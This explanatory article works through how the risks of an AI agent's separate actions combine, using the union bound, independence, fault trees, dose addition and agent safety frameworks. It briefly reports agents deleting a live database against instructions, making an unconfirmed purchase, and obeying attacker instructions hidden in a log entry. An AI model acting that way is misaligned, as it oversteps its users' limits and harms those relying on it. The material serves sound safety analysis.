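# Whether the risks of an agent's separate actions add, multiply or interact

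## What is being combined when an agent takes many actions

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, calling other software, sending messages and spending money. One task can take hundreds of these steps. Nearly all of them are harmless, but a few are not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase the user had not confirmed. Anyone deciding whether an agent may work unattended needs a risk figure for the whole task, but often has figures only for the separate steps. Risk aggregation is the problem of working out the risk of the whole task from the risks of its steps.

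An *action* is one step by which an agent affects the world or its own information, such as a tool call, a payment, a message or a search. A *run* is the full sequence of actions an agent takes on one task (many papers call this a trajectory or episode). In this section, *per-action risk* means the probability that one action causes harm; elsewhere it can mean that probability times the size of the harm. An error that the agent repairs before it hurts anyone does not count as harm here. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that formulas that multiply the success probabilities of steps assume that one failed step makes the whole run fail, which is not true of an agent that retries a failed call.

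Suppose an office agent answers a company's mail, books travel and pays invoices. One run takes 100 actions, and each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, such as paying the wrong supplier or including a confidential file in an outgoing message. An assessor could defend saying that the chance of at least one harm during the run is at most 10%, is 9.52% or is 0.1%, depending on what she knows about how the failures tend to occur together.

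### Three answers for one run

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the per-action risks of n actions. The *union bound* is the sum:

P(at least one harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Adding the actions' separate chances of harm gives an upper limit on the chance that a run contains any harm. This holds however the actions depend on each other, so the assessor needs only the separate chances. The sum can be too high because it counts a run with two harms twice. For the office agent, the sum is 100 × 0.1% = 10%, and the true chance is that high only if no run contains more than one harm.

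The *independence formula* multiplies the chances that each action goes well and subtracts the product from 1:

P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For the office agent, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.52%. The assessor now needs to know that the actions fail independently, so that a failure at one leaves the others' chances of failing unchanged. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that the same expression is still a valid upper limit if each action's chance of failing, given that everything before it went well, does not exceed its stated figure. This condition is weaker than independence, but ordinary tests of each action on its own do not establish it either.

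Now suppose that all failures share one source, which engineers call common-cause failure. On one day in a thousand, the agent loads a corrupt address book and every action goes wrong. Each action still has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, but the 100 actions fail together or not at all, so the chance of at least one harm in the run is also 0.1%.

The address book marks the lower end of what is possible. The *Fréchet bounds*, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give both ends:

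max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one harm) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The chance that at least one action goes wrong is no lower than the largest single chance and no higher than the sum of the chances, capped at 1. Either extreme is possible, depending on how the failures are related, so an assessor who knows only the separate chances cannot justify a narrower range. For the office agent, with 100 actions at 0.1% each, the range is 0.1% to 10%. At 1,000 actions, the lower end is still 0.1%, but the sum reaches 100% and is no longer informative. The formula for independent actions gives 63.2%.

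Multiplication is exact under any dependence if the assessor uses, for each action, the chance of harm *given that no earlier action in the run has done harm*. Lin and colleagues set out this version, which shows why the three answers differ. With the corrupt address book, the first action has a 0.1% chance of harm and the other 99 have none, because a first action that goes well rules out the corrupt file. Under independence, the chance stays at 0.1% throughout. If two harms never occur in one run, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.111% by the last action, and multiplication gives a total chance of harm of exactly 10%.

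Few assessors have those conditional chances. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independent parameters and calls the assumption "rarely justified". The paper is about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, not office work, but it describes an obstacle that applies to both, which is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. Ten parameters have 45 pairs, and 100 actions have 4,950. Even knowing how often every pair of steps fails together would not determine the chance that at least one step fails. Li constructs two cases with three steps each. In both, every step fails half the time and every pair of steps fails together 27% of the time, yet at least one step fails in 73% of runs in one case and 96% in the other. If the steps were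 independent, the figure would be 87.5%.

An assessor with records of many complete runs can count the runs that ended in harm instead of combining the risks of separate actions. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for deciding when to accept an agent's run, also works with whole runs. It allows complicated dependence between the actions inside a run and requires calibration data across runs. But if harm occurs in one run in a thousand, counting harmful runs requires thousands of comparable runs.

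### Any harm, expected loss and tail loss

So far the question has been whether anything goes wrong. In practice, people ask at least as often how much the agent loses on average and how much it loses in the worst runs. Suppose each harm by the office agent costs $1,000. The *expected total loss* is the average loss over many runs. The *tail loss* is the average loss over a small share of the worst runs, here the worst 1%.

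| How the failures go together | Chance of any harm | Expected total loss | Tail loss (worst 1% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in one run | 10% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Independently | 9.52% | $100 | about $1,480 |
| All from one shared cause | 0.1% | $100 | $10,000 |

The averages in the middle column are all the same, because averages add regardless of how the harms depend on each other. Li makes the same point about the expected number of failed steps. The outer columns change in opposite directions. The agent whose harms share a cause is a hundred times less likely to cause any harm than the agent whose harms never coincide, but its tail risk is ten times worse, because one run in a thousand loses $100,000.

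Adding the expected losses of separate actions gives the exact total expected loss, and adding their probabilities of harm gives an upper limit on the chance of any harm. Neither sum shows how likely very large losses are. If the harms are independent, the independence formula gives the chance of any harm, but it does not give a loss figure by itself. In a similar argument about policy, Jackson and colleagues say that whether a system has crossed a risk threshold and which safeguard helps most are separate questions, and that one model built for both may distort the answers.

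*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a control method for agents that gives every step a cost and combines the costs in the simplest way, by adding them over the run. It then limits the tail of that total rather than its average, because an average can hide rare disasters. If a share ε of runs has an extreme cost C and the rest have almost no cost, the average is about ε × C, which can be small even when C is very large. The method measures the tail by averaging the costs above a cutoff, with more weight on worse outcomes. Before each action, it calculates this tail average for the cost the action might add and compares it with what remains of a budget for the whole run, so a risky early step leaves less of the budget for later steps.

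Rabanser and colleagues follow an older engineering definition of risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability average, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise look reliable. This only partly prevents rare, severe harm from being hidden, because risk defined this way is itself an average. On their scale, a low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one has a weight of 1.0, so an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores the same as one with high-severity violations in 1%. Only the worst violation in each task counts, so a run in which the office agent makes 100 wrong payments would score no worse than a run in which it makes one such payment.

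### Three meanings of "multiply"

People who say that risks multiply may mean any of three calculations, and the results can differ by a factor of a hundred.

The *joint-failure product* is the chance that several independent safeguards or conditions all fail together. It multiplies chances of failure, so it falls with every safeguard added, whereas the independence formula multiplies chances of success and gives a risk that rises with every action added. The office agent's 0.1% risk per action could itself be a joint-failure product. If the agent drafts a bad action 2% of the time, and the checking tool that has to approve each draft fails 5% of the time, the chance of harm is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, because harm requires both. An assessment can therefore use the joint-failure product within each action and the independence formula across the run. Engineers lay out such combinations in a fault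 tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes.

Positive correlation between failures makes it less likely that at least one step fails, but more likely that both fail. Li calculates both chances for two steps that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.298, the average he measured between the two stages of a system for detecting network intrusions. The chance that at least one step fails drops from 9.75% under independence to 8.33%, while the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.67%, nearly sevenfold. Assuming independence here slightly overstates the risk of a chain in which any failure does harm, and greatly understates the risk that a pair of safeguards both fail. For the office agent, the worst case is a checker that fails on exactly the drafts the agent gets wrong, perhaps because both run on the same language model. The per-action risk is then the smaller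 of the agent's and the checker's failure chances, 2%, and the union bound over 100 actions exceeds 100%.

The third meaning comes from epidemiology. A *relative risk* is the risk with some exposure divided by the risk without it, and researchers ask whether the relative risks of two exposures multiply when a person has both. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos and 4.50% for people with both. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so under the product rule the risk with both would be about 53 times the baseline. The observed risk was 41 times the baseline. The product rule here describes one exposure scaling up the effect of another, not the multiplication of probabilities of separate events, and independence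 of failures does not imply it.

### Interaction depends on the scale

Smoking and asbestos appear to weaken each other on the ratio scale, because together they raise the risk to 41 times the baseline, while multiplying their separate ratios predicts 53 times. In percentage points, they appear to strengthen each other. Smoking adds 0.84 points and asbestos adds 0.56, which on top of the baseline predicts a risk of 1.51%, but the actual risk is three times that.

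Risks *interact* when the combined risk differs from the risk expected under a stated no-interaction rule. The interaction is called *synergy* if the combined risk is higher than expected and *antagonism* if it is lower. The rule must be stated because the choice of rule can change whether the risks count as interacting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent leaks a confidential file in 1% of runs when it neither reads outside web pages (A) nor may send mail to outsiders (B). The figure is 2% with A alone, 3% with B alone, and 6% with both.

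- Adding the extra risks predicts 1% + 1% + 2% = 4%. The actual 6% is two points higher, so there is synergy.
- Multiplying the relative risks predicts 2 × 3 = 6 times the baseline, or 6%. There is no interaction.
- The independence formula, with the baseline, A and B as three separate causes of a leak, predicts 3.98%. There is synergy again.

Multiplying with the independence formula gives almost the same answer as adding, and both answers are well below the one from multiplying the relative risks. Whether risks "add or multiply" can therefore make almost no difference at small probabilities, or it can make the difference between 4% and 6%, depending on which multiplication the speaker means.

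VanderWeele and Knol note that if two exposures both affect the outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both, so reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale conveys little. Kenah (2025) makes the point geometrically in *Rothman diagrams* and thinks it would be an astonishing coincidence if groups drawn at random agreed exactly on any one measure. His example is smoking and 20-year mortality among women in Newcastle. A single risk difference for younger and older women fits the data tolerably (p = 0.30), but a single risk ratio does not (p = 0.01). Toxicologists can also add doses instead of risks (dose addition), so *Testing Additivity in Lead and Benzo[a]pyrene-induced Neurodegeneration in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2026) defines additivity only relative to a chosen scale.

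VanderWeele and Knol recommend always looking at the additive scale when making decisions, because it shows differences in the number of cases. Permission to send mail triples the risk of a leak with or without web reading, so the ratio doesn't show where withdrawing the permission would prevent more leaks. If a company can withdraw it in only 100 runs, it prevents four leaks on average by choosing runs that read the web (6% down to 2%) and two by choosing runs that don't (3% down to 1%).

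The example is consistent with the union bound, which holds under any dependence, even though the separate figures add up to 4% and the true risk is 6%. The bound adds the chance of harm from each cause in the run as it actually happens, with A and B both present, whereas the 4% comes from runs in which A and B occurred apart. The same mismatch arises whenever an assessor tests an agent's actions one at a time and then sums the results. If reading a web page makes the next message more dangerous, the 0.1% she measured for the message alone is too low to use in the sum.

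## The case for adding the risks

Adding requires only one figure for each action. However the failures are related, the sum of the chances of harm is an upper limit on the chance of any harm, and the sum of the average losses is the exact average total loss. When the chances are small, their sum is also close to the result of the formula for independent failures. Adding also suits actions that use up the same reserve, such as the money in an account, because the amounts they use add up even when no single action does any harm.

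### Limits, averages and small chances

The union bound follows from counting the harmful actions in each run. The count is at least 1 in a run that contains any harm and 0 in a run without harm, so the average count is at least the share of runs that contain harm. The average count equals the sum of the per-action probabilities, so that sum is an upper bound on the probability that a run contains harm, however the failures are related.

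A designer can also start with a limit on the total risk and use the bound to divide it among the actions. Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance of harm per run. It can allow 0.4% for a payment, 0.1% for each of four messages and 0.2% for all the searches combined. If every action stays within its allowance, the run's risk stays within 1%, even if one corrupt file causes all the failures. The independence formula would permit slightly larger allowances, but these could push the total risk over 1% if failures occurred together less often than the formula assumes.

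An exact average matters most to a company that runs its agent many times. The office agent loses an average of $100 per run, so the company should expect to lose $1 million over 10,000 runs. The company can also value each safeguard separately. If a confirmation step cuts the expected loss from payments by $20 a run and leaves the other actions unchanged, it is worth up to $20 a run, whatever the expected losses from the other actions. This only works if the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. If two messages leak the same customer list, the sum counts the loss of secrecy twice, although it happens only once.

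Adding the per-action probabilities gives nearly the same answer as the independence formula when their total is small. If the probabilities add up to S, the formula gives a figure between S − S²/2 and S. The two rules therefore differ by at most half a percentage point when S is 10%, and by at most 0.005 points when S is 1%. The gap widens as the total grows. For 100 actions at 0.5% each, adding gives 50% and the formula gives 39.4%. Below a total of 10%, errors in the per-action figures matter far more than the choice of rule. An assessor who puts each action's risk at 0.1% when it is really 0.2% roughly halves the answer under either rule. Both rules give a figure that is much too high if all the failures share one cause.

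### Adding doses instead of probabilities

Toxicologists have a similar problem when people take in several chemicals at once, and for chemicals that act in similar ways they usually start by adding doses. *Dose addition*, or concentration addition, counts each chemical as a fraction of the dose that would produce a chosen effect by itself. The mixture should produce that effect when the fractions add up to 1:

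d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ + … + dₙ/Dₙ = 1

Here dᵢ is the dose of chemical i in the mixture, and Dᵢ is the dose that produces the effect when that chemical is used alone. Rodea-Palomares, González-Pleiter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Additivity and Interactions in Ecotoxicity of Pollutant Mixtures* that the equation assumes the chemicals behave like dilutions of one another. If 10 mg of A or 40 mg of B produces the effect alone, B acts like A at a quarter of the strength, and 5 mg of A with 20 mg of B should produce it together (0.5 + 0.5 = 1). By this rule, a mixture is synergistic if it produces the effect when the fractions add up to less than 1, and antagonistic if they must add up to more than 1.

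Regulators often know a safe limit for each chemical but not the full relation between dose and effect. They then use the *hazard index*, which divides each exposure by its limit and adds the results:

Hazard index = exposure₁/limit₁ + exposure₂/limit₂ + … + exposureₙ/limitₙ

Suppose a person's diet contains three pesticides that affect the same organ, each at 0.4 of its limit. An inspector who checks them one at a time finds each acceptable, but the hazard index, which is the sum of these fractions, is 1.2. *Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures in Foods* (González Combarros, González-García and colleagues, 2026) describes a value above 1 as a signal of possible concern that calls for closer assessment. It does not predict illness, because the limits contain safety margins, which differ between chemicals. To tell whether one chemical accounts for most of the total, the review describes dividing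 the index by its largest term. Here the result is 3, so all three pesticides contribute equally. If the fractions were 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, the index would still be 1.2, but the ratio would be 1.2 instead of 3, and the inspector could concentrate on the first pesticide.

Payments can add up in the same way. Suppose a company's account holds $10,000 more than it needs for Friday's wages, and the office agent pays three suppliers $4,000 each. A checker that compares each payment with the opening buffer approves all three, because each uses only 0.4 of it. Together they use 1.2 times the buffer, and the company is $2,000 short on Friday. The reserve could also be disk space or the minutes that a service can be offline. Privacy researchers keep a comparable budget for the information that repeated queries reveal.

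Adding the probabilities of harm would have missed the shortfall. Each payment alone has no chance of causing one, so the sum is 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, and the independence formula also gives 0. Dose addition adds up what the actions use, then calculates the chance of harm from the total. If f(d) is the chance of harm at dose d, adding doses gives f(d₁ + d₂ + d₃), while adding probabilities gives f(d₁) + f(d₂) + f(d₃). The two agree at every dose only if f is a straight line through zero. For the account, f is a step function, with no harm up to $10,000 and certain harm above it.

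A gradual curve can produce nearly as large a difference. Suppose a dose d of an invented poison harms a fraction f(d) = d⁴/(1 + d⁴) of the people exposed, so that a dose of 1 harms half of them. A dose of 0.4 harms 2.5%. For three such doses, adding the probabilities gives 7.5% and the independence formula gives 7.3%, but the combined dose of 1.2 harms 67%. At high doses the curve flattens, and adding the probabilities overstates the harm instead.

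The union bound still holds if the assessor measures the risk of each payment as it happens in the run. The first two payments then have no chance of causing a shortfall and the third has a 100% chance, so the risks add up to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

### A joint effect from eight ineffective doses

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested whether chemicals can have a visible effect together at doses too small to have one alone. They used genetically modified yeast to measure the response to eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone estrogen, including bisphenol A, parabens, hydroxylated PCBs and the plant compound genistein. *Figur, der viser blandingseffekter* (Nørgaard, Selck and Syberg, 2012), a short Danish account of the experiment, explains that the yeast contained a human estrogen receptor and that activating it turned the growth medium from yellow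 to red, so the color showed how strongly a chemical or the mixture acted on the receptor.

The researchers mixed the eight chemicals in proportion to their potency, so that no single one could account for the result. Each was below the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum effect, and well below its *no-observed-effect concentration*, the highest tested concentration at which the response does not differ detectably from that of untreated cells. Eight such effects add up to less than 8%, and the independence formula gives slightly less than that sum. With every chemical at half its no-observed-effect concentration, the mixture produced up to 40% of the maximum effect.

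Silva and colleagues found that dose addition predicted the measured responses very well. Adding the separate effects clearly underestimated the responses, as did independent action, the toxicologists' version of the independence formula. The test suited dose addition because all eight chemicals act on the same receptor in the yeast. It shows what can happen when exposures share a target, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

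*Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture of Estrogenic Chemicals* (Brian and colleagues, 2005) reports the same kind of result in live fish, with a joint effect above 50% from concentrations that had no effect singly. Such a result does not by itself establish dose addition. *The consequences of exposure to mixtures of chemicals* (Thrupp, Runnalls and colleagues) also reports a joint effect of this kind, on egg production in fish exposed to five synthetic steroid drugs, but independent action predicted it best. Rodea-Palomares and colleagues write that a chemical below its no-effect concentration contributes to the mixture under dose addition but not under independent action. That is true only if the chemical's effect at that concentration is really zero. An experiment can miss a small effect, and several small effects add up under either rule.

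Tests of agents have the same weakness. If an action causes harm 1% of the time, a test of 100 trials has more than a one-in-three chance of showing no harm. Yet a run of 50 such actions would have a nearly 40% chance of causing harm if the actions fail independently.

### Sums in agent frameworks

Several proposed safety frameworks for agents use sums, but they add different things. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, add scores within a single action. A language model, with human review where needed, scores the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility, in each context that matters. The framework then combines the scores:

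γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d)

In this formula, s is the score on dimension d in context c, p is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u is the weight of the dimension. Dividing by the total weight and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. With the sample thresholds, the software automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and refers those above 60 to a person. In one example, submitting a sign-up form on an untrusted website scores 58, so the agent first confirms which email address to use and verifies the user.

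Because AURA divides by the total weight, the score is an average, and low scores on other dimensions can mask a severe problem on one. An action that scores 0.9 on consent and 0.1 on five other equally weighted dimensions gets 23 out of 100, low enough for automatic approval. Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this and also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread, so that a reviewer can look at the outliers. But the thresholds apply to one action at a time. An agent could make 300 payments that each score 25, and under the sample thresholds none would go to a person for review.

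*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) keeps running totals over a whole task instead. Its motivating example is an agent that reads an attacker's instructions hidden in a log entry and then repeatedly restarts a service. The agent has permission for every restart, so a check on single actions approves them all, but the service stays offline. RATION takes some limits from the user's request, such as at most three emails, and blocks any call that would break them. It also counts all tool calls, the calls that change data or contact third parties, and the tokens (pieces of text) that the language model processes. Each count has its own threshold, by default the 95th percentile of past harmless runs on similar tasks.

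About 5% of ordinary runs will exceed any given threshold, so blocking every such run would interrupt a lot of harmless work. RATION instead holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half, so a threshold of 20 calls becomes 30 and then 45. The counts measure how unusual a run is rather than how close it is to causing harm. But Du and colleagues found that attacked runs used more calls and tokens than harmless runs of the same task, so the counts are still useful against attacks.

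The researchers switched on four of the controls in turn to see what each contributed. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks with hidden malicious instructions, and one domain of a second benchmark, DTap.

| Controls in force | Attacks that succeed, AgentDyn | Attacks that succeed, DTap (telecom) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Limits on single actions from the user's request | 22.4% | 17.2% |
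| Plus limits on totals from the request | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus thresholds on accumulated calls and tokens | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Running totals helped a great deal on AgentDyn but only a little on the telecom tasks, where the thresholds on calls and tokens stopped no additional attacks. On AgentDyn, those thresholds also reduced the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task, from 63.6% to 57.3%. The controls came in a fixed order, so the figures do not show how well the totals would work without the other controls.

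*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a running total for military agents. Each tool call has an irreversibility score, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for transmitting an authorization to release a weapon. When the sum of the scores over a mission reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must pause and ask a person for renewed authorization. The agent must also present its planned calls and their projected total in advance, so that the commander can step in before the budget runs out.

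Risks can also be added across a group of agents. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each and a joint budget of 25. The separate budgets add up to 40, but the group has to stop at 25, when the drones have used a little over 3 each on average. This can happen before any drone reaches its own limit. The problem is the same as with the three payments, except that each addition to the total comes from a different agent.

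The effect of a budget of 5 also depends heavily on how calls are scored. Fifty calls scored at 0.1 use as much of the budget as five irreversible calls scored at 1, and the budget alone would let a drone make all five before pausing. Sahoo lists calibration of the framework's measures as unfinished work, and the drone mission is an invented scenario, not a trial.

Sahoo's framework takes the lowest of six measures, rather than their sum, as its overall measure of human control. One of the six is the share of the irreversibility budget that remains. Du and colleagues compare each total with its own limit. In both designs, a good figure on one measure cannot offset a bad figure on another, as it can in AURA's weighted sum. Keeping separate totals is the better use of addition, because having numbers for both calls and irreversible changes does not mean that they use up the same budget.

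### When a sum misleads

The sum of the actions' probabilities of harm is the average number of harmful actions per run, which can exceed 1. A thousand actions at 0.2% each, for example, average two harmful actions per run. One objection to adding is that no probability can exceed 1, and a sum of 2 is indeed useless as a limit on the chance of any harm. A hazard index can also exceed 1, and a value of 1.2 for the three payments means that they exceed the buffer by a fifth.

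A sum also counts overlapping harms more than once. Papac Zjačić, Kušić and Lončarić Božić (2025), in *Mathematical models for predicting the toxicity of micropollutant mixtures in water*, point out that an organism killed by one chemical cannot die again from another, so for deaths it is often better to multiply the chances of survival. If two poisons each kill 60% of fish, adding gives an impossible 120% dead, while multiplying the survival chances gives 16% alive and 84% dead.

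As an estimate of the chance of any harm, the sum is too high by the average number of harms per run beyond the first. When the office agent's failures all come from one corrupt address book, one run in a thousand has 99 harms beyond the first, so the sum is 9.9 percentage points too high. Whether those 99 harms should count depends on the purpose of the estimate. Each wrong payment loses more money, so an estimate of losses has to include them all, but deleting the same database a second time may do no further damage.

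The most serious objection is that a sum can be zero when harm is certain. Suppose the office agent saves a salary file in a folder that only the finance department can open, and later makes the folder public so that a supplier can download a form. Saving the file is harmless while the folder is private, and making the folder public is harmless if it contains nothing confidential. An assessor who tests each action alone scores both at zero, so their weighted sum is zero whatever the weights. Dose addition does not help, because the two actions do not use up any common reserve.

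She can correct the sum by scoring each action in the state the run has reached, so that opening the folder carries the whole risk once the salary file is inside. Or she can treat the pair as its own event and add its probability to the total. Either way, she has to notice the dangerous combination first, and she can't tell from the separate scores which pairs to examine.

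## The case for multiplying the risks

If the office agent's actions fail for separate reasons, an assessor who accepts the figure for each action must also accept the total from the independence formula, because any other total would contradict her assumptions. That total is exact and never exceeds 100%. For 1,000 actions with a 0.2% chance of failure each, the formula gives 86.5%, while adding the probabilities gives 200%.

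Multiplying also suits harms that require several failures together, which a sum of separate scores can miss entirely. For example, an agent might save a salary file in a private folder and later make the folder public. Neither action does harm alone, but together they expose the file. If the agent saves confidential files there in 2% of runs and makes the folder public in 5%, and the two events are independent, both happen in 0.1% of runs. Multiplying helps only if the assessor has noticed that the actions are harmful in combination. Engineers look for such combinations by starting from the accident and working backward.

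### Fault trees

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and nuclear and aerospace engineers later adopted them. NASA's manual, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), describes the method. The analyst chooses one unwanted event, the *top event*, and asks what could directly cause it. She then asks the same about each cause until she reaches *basic events*, failures she can assign a probability. A *gate* connects each event to its causes. An event under an OR gate happens if at least one of its causes does, while an event under an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

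OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

If failures A and B are independent, the chance of B given A is the same as the chance of B, so the chance of both failures occurring, which an AND gate represents, is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B.

Take a tree, with invented figures, whose top event is that the office agent's account pays the wrong party. This can happen in two ways. The agent may select the wrong payee (W), which happens in 0.01 of payments, and the person who approves payments may miss the error (A), with probability 0.1. Or an intruder may misuse the agent's credentials (C), with probability 0.001 per payment, and the spending limit that should block the transfer may fail (L), with probability 0.2. With "+" for "or" and "·" for "and", the tree is:

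Wrong payment = W·A + C·L

A *cut set* is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is *minimal* if every event in it is necessary. This tree has two minimal cut sets, W·A and C·L. The combination W·A·C also leads to a wrong payment, but it is not minimal, because W and A are enough without C.

In a larger tree, the analyst writes one equation for each gate and substitutes until only basic events remain. If the wrong payee can come from a misread invoice (M) or an outdated supplier record (S), then W = M + S, and W·A becomes M·A + S·A, giving two cut sets instead of one. The analyst then deletes any combination that contains a smaller one. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) do this for a pressure tank rupture in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, and find 5 failures that each cause it alone and 24 pairs that cause it together.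 Some large trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, so software usually drops those with a probability below a cutoff such as one in a trillion.

The arithmetic for the wrong payment takes two steps:

- Within each cut set, the analyst multiplies, because every failure in it has to happen. W·A has probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and C·L has probability 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002.
- Across cut sets, she adds, because either one is enough. The total is 0.0012, or about one wrong payment in 830.

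The addition ignores the chance that both cut sets occur in the same payment. Engineers call this the *rare-event approximation*. If the four failures are independent, the exact figure is 0.0011998. Vesely and colleagues write that the approximation is generally within 10% when the total is below 0.1, and that any error overstates the probability. The risks in this tree therefore both add and multiply. If the agent makes 100 such payments in a run, and the payments are independent, the independence formula gives an 11.3% chance of at least one wrong payment.

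The products can also be used to decide which safeguard to improve first. The cut set with the missed approval accounts for 83% of the total, a share that Vesely and colleagues call its importance. Halving the approver's misses would cut the risk from 0.0012 to 0.0007, while halving the spending limit's failures would cut it only to 0.0011. Adding an independent safeguard can help much more. If each part fails about once in a thousand times, the probability of a cut set is about one in a thousand with one failure, one in a million with two and one in a billion with three. Adding up the parts' failure rates instead would make a system with more backups look worse.

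These very small numbers depend on the failures being independent. The 0.1 for missed approvals has to be the share of *wrong* payees that the approver misses, because the AND gate multiplies the chance of A by the chance of B given A. If she checks names against the same outdated supplier list that caused the agent's error, she may miss them all, which would be a common-cause failure. If she does, the total rises to 0.0102, more than eight times the original figure. Vesely and colleagues warn that when every cut set needs at least two failures, the calculated risk is useful mainly for comparing designs, since the true risk may be much higher. Stamatelatos and colleagues dismiss results of one in a billion or lower as fictitious, and say they generally mean that the analyst has missed a more likely route to the accident.

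This product is exact however the events depend on one another, as long as each probability is conditional on the events before it. Conditional probabilities also make the independence formula exact. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of an explosion caused by a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. The analyst multiplies the chance of a leak, the chance that a leak is large enough to explode, and the chance that a leak of that size meets a source of ignition.

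A harder problem with agents is that a fault tree contains only the failures someone thought of. One ground rule analysts have used, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, is to leave out human errors of commission, in which a person does something unforeseen, because the range of such actions is almost unlimited. An agent that deletes a database against instructions commits this kind of error. A fault tree therefore works best for an agent with a few narrow powers, such as making payments through one tool with fixed checks. For an agent that can run any command on a computer, the analyst may have to enter "the agent runs a destructive command" as a basic event and estimate its probability from tests, and the tree then does little to explain why it happens.

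### Poisons that act separately

Independent action is the toxicologists' version of the independence formula. Bliss (1939) introduced it in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, which sorts most cases of combined poisoning into three types. The first type covers poisons that "act independently and diversely". Cedergreen (2014) explains in *Quantifying Synergy* that Bliss treated death as a chance event. An organism exposed to two poisons with separate targets has to survive both, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

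If A alone kills 20% of fish and B alone kills 30%, the rule predicts that the mixture kills 44%. The simple product assumes that a fish's tolerance of A is unrelated to its tolerance of B, which may not be true even if the two poisons act on separate targets in the body. The mixture would kill only 30% if every fish killed by A were also among those killed by B, and 50% if no fish were sensitive to both.

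Independent action is the natural choice when chemicals do their damage by different mechanisms. ATSDR, the US health agency for toxic substances, considers dose addition most appropriate when chemicals affect the same end point by the same mechanism. *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations*, a review of methods for studying mold toxins, notes that applying independent action to chemicals that share a target can produce absurd results, such as a toxin interacting with itself. The invented poison from the discussion of dose addition harms 2.5% of people at a dose of 0.4 and 29% at 0.8. If an experimenter combines doses of 0.4 from two bottles without knowing that both contain this poison, independent action predicts harm to 4.9% of people. She finds harm to 29% and reports a strong synergy that does not exist.

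Regulators still tend to choose dose addition, even for chemicals with different mechanisms. According to Cedergreen, they do so because it generally predicts slightly larger effects, which makes it more cautious, and because it needs less data. Independent action requires knowing each chemical's effect at its exact dose in the mixture, but databases often list only one reference dose per chemical, such as the dose that produces a given effect. Experiments also show that dose addition very accurately predicts the toxicity of many mixtures of chemicals with different mechanisms. Regulators' preference for it is therefore only weak evidence that most chemicals share a mechanism.

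For agents, the available data usually suit independent action better than dose addition. An assessor can often estimate an action's failure rate, but she has no "dose" to add unless the actions use up something measurable, such as money in an account. A payment to the wrong supplier and a message to the wrong customer have no common unit except the damage they do. If the two errors also have unrelated causes, independent action is the better model.

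### Small errors over a long task

People who doubt that agents can handle long tasks often argue from compounding errors. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and the agent must get every step right, then:

P(whole task succeeds) = rⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right sounds reliable, but its chance of finishing a task falls below one half at 69 steps.

| Reliability of each step | Steps at which success falls below one half | Chance of success over 100 steps |
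|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 99.0% |

Vesely and colleagues use the same formula for a machine part that has a fixed chance of failing each time someone uses it. The argument is valid, and it explains why improving from 99% to 99.9% success per step, which is barely visible in a short test, allows tasks ten times as long. Its weakness is that it assumes every error is final. If an agent with 99% success per step repairs 80% of its errors before they matter, only 0.2% of steps cause a lasting failure, and its chance of completing the task falls below one half at 347 steps instead of 69. The formula should therefore use the rate of unrepaired errors, which a test of single steps does not measure.

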